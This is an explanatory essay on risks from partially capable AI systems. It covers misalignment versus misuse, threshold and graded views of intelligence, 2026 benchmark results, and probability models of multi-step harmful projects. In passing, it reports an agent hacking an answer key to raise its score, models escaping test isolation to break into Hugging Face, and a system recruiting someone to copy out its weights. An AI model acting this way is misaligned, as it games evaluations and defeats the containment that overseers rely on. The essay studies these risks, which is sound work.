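# Risks from partially capable AI systems that pursue narrow goals and depend on human upkeep

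## What are partially capable AI systems, and what is the dispute about?

A partially capable AI system matches or exceeds people at some important tasks and fails at others. The AI systems in wide use in 2026 fit that description. They depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and people mostly have them work on something limited, such as a bug, a report or a test. Researchers disagree about how much harm such systems could do, and part of the disagreement comes from treating separate properties as one.

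One example of a partially capable AI system is a software agent that finds security flaws in computer programs better than most professionals do. Its operators have told it to get the highest score it can on a test of hacking skill. If the power supply in its server fails, a technician has to replace it, and if nobody pays for the servers, the agent stops. People who focus on the agent's skill will probably find it alarming, while those who focus on its dependence on people probably will not.

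The case is invented, but each part of it has a real counterpart. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a joint effort to secure widely used software, the AI developer Anthropic claims that its model Claude Mythos Preview can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company is describing its own product, but its claims are specific.

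Current AI systems also have real weaknesses, some of them odd. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that current AI lacks, describes how the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly failed at a chess endgame task. The agent never wrote a short check of whether the positions it proposed were valid, although it had feedback, tools and chess libraries already loaded. The paper attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own performance and changing course when it goes badly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the general pattern "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and newer systems may well have lost some of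 these weaknesses and kept others.

### Models, training and agents

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output, such as an answer or a prediction. Instead of writing out rules for this, developers of modern models start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. They run very large numbers of examples through the network, and each time the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the weights. This process is called training. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most expensive stage gives the model the patterns in a huge body of data, and later stages refine its behaviour. One later method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't want. The reward is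 only a number that guides the next adjustment to the weights.

Developers set a model's goal indirectly, by choosing training examples and a scoring method that produce a system whose outputs tend to score highly. An operator may then add an instruction in plain words. Such a system's "goal" is the outcome its actions tend towards, whether because of training, the instruction or both. The word does not imply consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of the routes from AI to disaster, similarly argues that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what its operators permit, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, and that it can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile.

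An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes a series of actions towards an objective. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats, often with no person watching. Most of the worry about misdirected AI is about agents because they can affect the world directly, while a model that only answers questions affects it through the people who read its answers.

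### Skill, goal and independence

The flaw-finding agent has three distinct properties, none of which determines either of the others. Breadth of skill is the range of tasks it can do. Breadth of goal is the range of subjects and the length of time its objective covers. Independence is how far, and for how long, it could keep operating without people.

The range of an AI system's skills is separate from the scope of its goal. A chess engine has one skill, in which it beats every human player, and its objective is to win the game on the board. A general model that can write software and discuss case law has broad skills, but when it is asked to correct the spelling in a letter, its objective for that task is as small as the chess engine's. The term "narrow AI" obscures this distinction. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as a system designed for one task or a few similar ones,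 such as playing chess. That definition concerns skills, not goals, so a system with a narrow goal may be very far from narrow AI. Conversely, a trading program that can only buy and sell shares may have the objective of making as much money as it can, with no upper limit or end date.

A computer worm shows that a system can be independent without having much skill or a broad goal. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Most worms contain no AI, use only one or two techniques, and are built to spread. Yet a worm runs without anyone paying for it or supervising it, and its author may have no way to stop it. In this respect it is more independent than a model that can pass a bar examination but stops running when a company switches off a server.

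Even so, the worm runs on computers that other people power and repair. Independence from a program's maker therefore falls far short of independence from humanity. Some AI models are already independent of their makers. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download. But no AI is independent of humanity. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. By this she meant AI systems and machinery that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died, and she wrote that present systems clearly lack the abilities this would take.

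### Misaligned action and misuse

If a criminal gets hold of the flaw-finding agent and points it at a hospital, that is misuse, because the agent does what its user asks and the bad intention is the user's. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. If the operators ask only for a high score and the agent breaks into the computer that holds the answer key, the break-in is a misaligned action, because nobody asked for it or wanted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar case. During tests of hacking skill in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

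Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misalignment more narrowly. They require that the system "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent, though they use the word broadly enough to cover even a bias absorbed in training. If the system lacks the relevant information altogether, they call the harm a mistake. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. They expect ordinary testing and engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They also separate out harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the outcome.

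People can misuse an AI system that is neither misaligned nor generally competent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing harmless drug molecules so that it was rewarded for toxicity instead of penalized. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, though only as designs. The system had a single skill and worked as its users had directed.

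The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company. Reducing one danger may also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are discussing future, generally intelligent systems, but the problem also applies to less capable ones, since an agent that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too.

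The Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* notes that many people who hear that AI might be dangerous think only of misuse, and find the idea of AI itself acting against humans comical. The difference matters a lot for partially capable systems. A person who misuses such a system makes up for what it lacks by doing the planning it is bad at, paying for the servers and replacing the power supply. When the system acts on its own, its weaknesses and its dependence on people might hold it back, and the dispute is about whether they do.

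### The two inferences

The reassuring position rests on two inferences:

1. This system is not generally competent, so it is not dangerous.
2. This system needs us, so it will not, or cannot, ruin us.

The first argument starts from breadth of skill and the second from independence. Neither mentions the system's goal. Both need a further premise to be valid. The first needs the premise that harm of the relevant size takes general competence. The second combines two arguments, that the system "will not" cause such harm and that it "cannot", and either could fail while the other holds. The "will not" argument assumes that the system has aims its own breakdown would frustrate, and that its behaviour takes this into account. The "cannot" argument assumes nothing about aims, but relies on people withdrawing their support in time, or on the harm being of a kind that a system could not complete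 once its suppliers were gone.

The first inference is natural for people who think a system either has general intelligence or does not. Thane Ruthenis writes in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth expect capability to jump sharply when a system gains general intelligence. All three researchers are very worried about what would follow. On the other side, Sienicki and Sienicki hold that more limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

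On the second inference, a post from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI would probably doom itself if it killed everyone before proving it could run its own power grid and make its own chips. The post restricts this argument to systems with long-term goals. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the delay this implies offers little reassurance, because an AI that had already gained control would not need to hurry.

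### Serious harm, catastrophe and extinction

The words "dangerous" and "ruin" don't specify how great the harm is. Serious harm is grave for the people it reaches, but a society can absorb it. An example is the 1995 attack in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult wanted to end the world, so the size of an aim is a poor guide to the size of the result. A catastrophe is very great harm that some people survive, while extinction leaves no survivors.

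The last two differ more than they seem to. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives an example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

Writers on AI divide this scale at different points. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean an incident large enough to harm humanity significantly, which would be far larger than the Tokyo attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call a catastrophe existential if humanity could never recover from it, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the long-term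 future but might stay alive and prosperous. They also insist that proving severe disruption does not prove extinction. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain how the first failure spreads, why nobody manages to stop it and why no group of survivors recovers, with separate evidence for each step.

So the two inferences can hold for one size of harm and fail for another. A single case of a narrow system badly hurting people would refute the first inference for serious harm but barely weaken it for extinction. Bengio and colleagues' answers also differ by size of harm. They report that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks, but they judged, before the incidents of 2026, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently.

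Dependence on people matters most for the most extreme harm, human extinction. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction, and one is the ability to keep operating without humans. Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would stop working too. But she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work.

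## Is AI competence graded or binary?

The argument that a system is safe because it lacks general competence assumes that a system can lack it, and researchers disagree about whether that is possible. On the binary view, a system either has general intelligence or does not. On the single-scale view, every system has some amount of it, so a chess program, a chatbot and a person all fall on one line from weak to strong. On the many-scales view, a system has a separate level of ability for each kind of task, and there is no correct way to add the levels up.

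The reassuring argument is strongest if AI competence is binary, because weak systems would then differ in kind from the ones to worry about.

### The argument for a threshold

Thane Ruthenis defends the binary view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He holds that a system either is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or isn't, "with nothing in-between".

Ruthenis begins with an analogy from the theory of computation. A pocket calculator that only does arithmetic can't run a word processor, however fast it is, because it isn't Turing complete. A set of rules for handling data is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. General-purpose computers meet this standard, so they can run a word processor and imitate the calculator or any other computer. Rules that fall even slightly short can't imitate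 every other computer, so he concludes that some important capabilities are all or nothing. His second analogy is probability theory, where a few simple requirements on sound reasoning allow only one set of rules. He suggests that the world may likewise allow only one way to build certain capabilities.

Ruthenis then argues that general intelligence is a capability of this sort. He claims that people can model any mathematical object because they can keep replacing many small things with one larger thing, such as a series of chess moves with a strategy, or a crowd of traders with a market. People do run out of memory and time, but he considers these limits of quantity, which pen and paper can ease. He also thinks that anything acting in a world much larger than its own mind needs the same ability. It can't store the whole world, so it has to work with simplified patterns, and it can't know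 in advance what those patterns will look like when it moves from, say, chemistry to biology, so it must be able to model anything. On his account, humans have a single general ability that any generally capable machine would also need.

Ruthenis describes this general reasoning ability as always working towards some outcome, so asking it to reason without an objective is like running a search with no query. The objective can be anything and can change from one moment to the next.

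If Ruthenis is right, AI systems will become much more capable once they have the general ability and enough computing power to use it. Safety methods developed on earlier systems will then fail, because the new system can invent ways of thinking that those methods were never built to detect. He also predicts that nobody can build a machine that does original mathematics but is incapable of deceit, because inventing a new field of mathematics takes the same machinery as inventing a scheme. A system without that machinery would be of little use for research and would lack "truly transformative capabilities". A defender of the reassuring argument could use that last point.

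He concedes that the general ability might first appear in a weak form, with little computing power, inside a system that mostly runs on specialised habits. He points out that modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations. Such a "weak AGI" could not easily take over the world, and researchers could in theory learn from it. But it would behave almost exactly like a system with no general ability, so he expects them to miss the chance.

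The analogies show that some capabilities are all-or-nothing, but not that intelligence is one of them. To argue that it is, Ruthenis relies heavily on the claim that humans can understand anything. When a reader asked what he would expect to see if there were no threshold, he answered that animals would think in more varied ways, people would watch octopuses carry out successful plans without understanding how the plans worked, and much of the universe would be incomprehensible. He sees nothing like this. But a process too complex for any human to grasp would probably look like noise, so the lack of any known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

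### Replies to the threshold argument

A commenter on the post accepts the analogy with Turing completeness but uses it to argue against the post. The threshold for Turing completeness is extremely low. Computers with a single type of instruction can reach it, and so does Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. If intelligence is similar, simple neural networks of the mid-1990s may already have passed the threshold, and developers have been working with systems above it ever since.

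Ruthenis replied that a Turing-complete part somewhere inside a system isn't enough. The system needs that flexibility in how it handles its own concepts, and he thinks it must first have a large stock of concepts and rules of thumb. Otherwise, he wrote, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have worked. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the analogy with Turing completeness, which was attractive because nothing about Turing completeness is gradual, while a system can build up a large stock of concepts gradually.

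Another commenter noted that the sharp line between Turing-complete machines and lesser ones depends on unlimited memory. Real minds differ by degrees in memory and speed. They also differ in knowledge, which grows in discrete steps but doesn't divide minds into two classes. Language let early humans handle problems that other apes could not. Writing, and later the concept of a Turing machine, let people handle still more. When the commenter tried to treat general intelligence as binary, they alternated between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals do.

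The strongest objection to Ruthenis came from a third commenter, who accepted that there is a threshold but denied that much follows from it. The commenter rejected the claim that general intelligence is binary but agreed that one part of it, universality (the ability to model anything), is. The commenter expected a system to become universal when steadily rising quantities, such as the generality of the rules it has learned, passed some level, and thought that adaptability and the pursuit of goals would probably increase continuously. On this view, the system's abilities need not jump when it crosses the threshold. Ruthenis answered that crossing matters because the system can then build new ideas on its own earlier ideas without waiting for outside correction, and this feeds on itself. The commenter agreed that this would be a new feedback loop but saw no reason to expect it to be much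 stronger than existing ones, such as better AI helping researchers to build better AI.

A geometric series from the same discussion shows how a threshold and a gradual rise can go together. The sum a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … equals a/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. Here a can represent the value of a system's first idea, and r the fraction of each idea's value that carries over to the next. The total is 2a when r is 0.5, 2.5a at 0.6, about 3.3a at 0.7, 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9. When r reaches 1 the total grows without limit, so there is a real threshold, but the total has already grown fivefold between 0.5 and 0.9. If intelligence behaves anything like this sum, a system can be below the threshold and still be very capable, and the binary view is no reason to feel reassured about it.

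### One scale or many

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula in 2007 that puts any system on a single scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, use it as an example of the belief that intelligence is one universal capacity. In simplified notation it reads:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test and μ is one environment, such as a game or a job. V(π, μ) is how well the system does in that environment, and w(μ) is that environment's weight. Multiplying each result by its weight and adding up the products gives Υ, the system's intelligence.

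The weights matter a great deal for uneven systems. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 at finding software flaws and 0.1 at repairing servers, while a technician scores 0.4 and 0.7. If flaw-finding has a weight of 0.8 and repair has 0.2, the agent scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.46. If the weights are swapped, the technician scores higher with the same abilities, 0.64 to 0.26.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They argue against a single scale because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a correct list of them or correct weights for them. They write that a researcher could combine scores on component abilities into an overall intelligence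 of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would produce a very different number. They also doubt that humans are the natural standard, since people handle language easily but abstract logic badly, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea.

If abilities tend to rise and fall together, a single scale is easier to defend, because the choice of weights hardly matters to which systems come out on top. Larger AI models have tended to improve on many kinds of task at once. Oldenburg and colleagues report that researchers who believe in a single capacity read this as progress towards it, while those who believe in many see models getting better at the particular tests people chose to set. The dispute therefore depends partly on how strongly abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is strong when the correlations are low and much less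 so when they are high.

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems that combine superhuman skills with surprising deficits. The term alludes to people who have a cognitive disability and one extraordinary skill, such as naming the weekday of any date in history. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt the idea but prefer the term "strange intelligence", because "savant" has a history of stereotyping autistic people. They endorse Schneider's warning that people may be waiting for AI to become like a normal human before it becomes superhuman, when it may never pass through that stage. An AI could go from savant to something more powerful while still failing at things a child can do, which would surprise anyone watching for a humanlike machine.

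One silly mistake doesn't prove that an AI system understands nothing, because every system has blind spots. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a difference, and an image-recognition program will then label it as something absurd. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

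An AI system's strong performance on one task is not a reliable guide to its other abilities. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with other abilities, but a machine with a different design could do well on the test without having them.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which Oldenburg and colleagues discuss, gives a separate warning about forecasting general intelligence. Commentators have hailed narrow successes, including the chess computer Deep Blue and the early language model GPT-2, as first steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell objects that these successes may not lie on the path to it, and that an unexpected obstacle may stand in the way. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Her warning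 should not reassure anyone about narrow skills, because a system can get better at breaking into computers without getting any closer to general intelligence.

### The uneven results of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its test results are a good case for comparing the three views. According to OpenAI's own figures in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that would occupy specialists. The announcement also reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, where a model has to operate ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured 69 per cent on a benchmark of business workflows, the best result of any model at the time.

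GPT-6 Astra did worse at controlling a simulated robot. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model writes code to direct the robot while separate software keeps it balanced. The model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and is then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, with credit for partly finished tasks.

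All nine models in the test steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of using its fingers. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its robotics tests. Models could navigate simple environments when they had ready-made movement software, but when they controlled a robot's grip at a low level, they completed the full task at most 5.5 per cent of the time.

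Astra's mathematics and housework scores can't be compared directly, because each test has its own scale and its own mix of easy and hard tasks. A mathematics score twice as high as the housework score therefore doesn't show that Astra is twice as good at mathematics. Its abilities look uneven only in comparison with people's, since very few people can solve the FrontierMath problems and nearly all can load a washing machine. Even this comparison is a little unfair to the model, because people load washing machines with hands they have used all their lives. A person who had to do it by writing code to control unfamiliar hands might also make mistakes.

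Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives the newest comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. It ranks Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on a version of the exam called HLE-Diamond, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This ranking doesn't show how many questions GPT-6.2 Astra still gets wrong.

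A weakness can also shrink quickly. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 in the same robot test, about 25 points more than the model OpenAI had released in September. It earned full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt, but it still couldn't do the laundry. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke a dish at least once, although the testers had told them it was fragile.

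Robots with specialised training are improving too. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges that he expected to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A list of things AI can't do is therefore a poor basis for long-term reassurance, whichever view of intelligence is right.

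The many-scales view fits Astra's results most easily, since it predicts an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses. The single-scale view can treat the failures as missing pieces that engineers will supply, and it would predict a rise like the one from 46.1 to 71.0. On Ruthenis's view, the results provide very little evidence about whether the system has general ability, because a weak AGI and a system with no general ability might both be clumsy with robot hands they had never learned to use.

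### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a test of the general ability that Ruthenis has in mind. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so someone who finishes every game but takes more actions than the baseline gets less than 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

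The test's set-up greatly affected the score. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the official harness was holding back the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game's record once it grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public games almost tripled.

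| Model | Games | Harness | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Unpublished | Standard | 0.4% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | Standard | 7.8% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Keeps reasoning, summarises | 38.3% | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize, September 2026 |
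| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Keeps reasoning, summarises | 99.9% | ARC Prize, September 2026 |

Much of this evidence can be read as support for a threshold. On the standard harness alone, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from almost zero to well over 50 per cent within months. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and reports that, with the better harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize also found that once a model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. The foundation had expected AI to need far more trial and error than people do, if it could solve the games at all.

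Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of each game. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote tools to suit the game. For one maze it first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and another for predicting the movements of patrols. These tools look a lot like new methods, although Ruthenis argued in 2023 that language models have no mechanism for making new methods and only fill in the blanks of those they absorbed in training.

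There is also plenty of evidence for gradual progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison between 7.8 and 99.9 per cent mixes two harnesses. With the better harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than its best result on the standard one. Much of the leap therefore came from letting the model remember what it had already worked out. On the standard harness, Astra's scores at different levels of effort range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, with several values in between. The all-or-nothing pattern that ARC Prize noticed applies to one game at a time, so a model that grasps six games out of ten completely and the other four not at all is still only partly competent at learning new games.

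Ruthenis might not be impressed, since he wrote in 2023 that success at a new game proves little because the game may closely resemble ones the model has already absorbed. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and it notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, went further at the launch and suggested that people may look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

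Whether competence is graded or binary, it depends on both the model and the software around it (the harness), which someone can change in an afternoon. Laurente-Ticong describes the same effect with physical robot arms. When engineers gave Astra better control tools, it stood three bottles upright in ten out of ten attempts, up from five out of ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A finding that a model lacks some ability is therefore about one set-up and may not hold in another.

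### What would count against each view

The binary view is the hardest to test because, if it is right, the decisive property will stay hidden until it is too late. Ruthenis says that inventing a new field of science would prove general intelligence, but he thinks only a dangerously superhuman system could do it. In the comments he considered the easier test of asking an AI for discoveries that scientists made after its training data ends. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the AI might succeed by combining ideas that were already close together, but if they came several decades later, most humans would fail too. There may be a suitable gap in between, but he doesn't know how to find it.

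Ruthenis's view makes one testable prediction, that the ability to do original research and general scheming ability develop together. A long run of new concepts and theorems from systems that stayed bad at planning and deceit would be strong evidence against it. There are already hints of this. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the same model scored 7.8 per cent on simple puzzle games. But the harness explains part of the low score, and Ruthenis could reply that the proof only recombined known ideas.

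Large and lasting reversals, in which one model is far ahead on some tasks and far behind on others, would undermine the single-scale view. The comparisons from November 2026 include a modest reversal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines many tests into one number, but trails it by 13.5 points with the simulated robot. However, these two models take the top two places on both, and such agreement would count against the many-scales view if it held across a much wider range of tasks. The best evidence against many scales would be a model that trained on one subject and improved at everything.

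Oldenburg and colleagues observe that people who believe in one general capacity worry mainly about superintelligence, while those who believe in many capacities look for separate dangers in separate fields. The second group rejects the argument that a system is safe because it isn't generally competent, since a system can be dangerous in one field while incompetent in others. The argument is stronger on Ruthenis's view, at least for the most extreme harms. But it applies only to systems below the threshold, and he gives no way to check from the outside whether a system is below it.

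## Can gradual improvement cause a sudden rise in danger?

Even if AI competence improves gradually, the danger can rise quickly, because many harmful projects fail unless every step succeeds. A burglar who gets past the fence and the alarm but can't open the safe gets nothing. An AI system that can do most of the steps may also achieve nothing until a modest improvement lets it do them all.

### Chains of necessary steps

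Suppose a project has n steps, all of them necessary, and an agent completes each with probability p. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next, the chance of completing the first two is p × p, and the chance of completing all n is pⁿ. For a project of 32 steps this gives:

| Success rate per step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
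|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.7 | Less than one in a million |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When p rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the agent gets less than twice as far on average, but it finishes the whole project more than five times as often. Someone who tracked only average progress would see a steady improvement and miss the leap in finished projects.

An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 per cent makes only a tenth as many errors, so the improvement may not seem gradual. How fast the danger rises therefore depends on how fast errors become rarer. Suppose an agent fails at 20 per cent of steps and each new model, released four months after the last, halves the error rate. The agent's chance of finishing a 32-step task is less than one in a thousand at the start, 3 per cent after four months, 19 per cent after eight and 44 per cent after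 a year. That rise takes a year, which is quick compared with the time most governments take to pass a law.

The jump can be bigger when a system finds some steps much harder than others. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of 31 steps in a 32-step task, but 1 per cent of the time at the other, will finish 0.7 per cent of its attempts. If it learns to do the hard step as well as the others, it will finish 72 per cent, about a hundred times as many. Partially capable systems have uneven skills like this. A person who supplies the missing skill, or an engineer who adds a tool for it, can cause the same jump without changing the model.

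### Repeated attempts and the risk of discovery

An agent that fails may be able to try again. If each attempt at the whole project succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 3.4 per cent, 20 attempts give about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. An operator can run 20 copies at once, so 20 attempts needn't take longer than one.

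Each attempt may also alert defenders. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, leads defenders to discover the agent and stop it for good with probability d, or fails unnoticed with probability r = 1 − q − d, in which case the agent tries again. The chance of eventual success is then q + rq + r²q + … = q/(1 − r) = q/(q + d). If q is 3.4 per cent and d is 30 per cent, this is about 10 per cent, even with no limit on attempts.

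Detection therefore cancels most of the benefit of persistence for a weak agent, but less of it for a better one. If the agent succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, q is 19 per cent, and with the same risk of discovery its chance of eventual success is 39 per cent. It is also a strong assumption that detection stops the agent for good. Arresting a burglar stops him, but defenders who block one copy of an agent may face another the next day.

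### Why real attempts differ from the formulas

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose an agent completes 99 per cent of steps on the easy half of company networks and 81 per cent on the hard half. Its average is still 90 per cent per step, but it finishes 36 per cent of its attempts instead of 3.4 per cent, nearly always on the easy networks. Retrying helps much less than the formula implies, because 20 attempts on one hard network have only about a 2 per cent chance of producing a success. An agent that can attack any network will therefore soon find an easy one, but retrying gains it little if it has to get into a particular network.

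AI agents show this pattern. METR, a non-profit that tests them, ran a GPT-5 agent several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent notices each failed step and gets one more independent try at it, a 90 per cent chance per step becomes 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3.4 to 72 per cent. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, concluded that greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes were among the main reasons why AI could do longer tasks. An alternative route can also help. If it takes 16 steps instead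 of 32, an agent with a 90 per cent chance per step and no retries has a 19 per cent chance of finishing, up from 3.4 per cent. But an early error may also spoil later steps that the agent would otherwise have got right.

### METR's time horizons

METR uses the time a task takes a human expert as a measure of its difficulty. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR's fitted curve gives the agent an even chance of success. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits this curve to the results:

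S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, S(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

By early 2026 the best agents were almost too capable for the test to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

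On 20 November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

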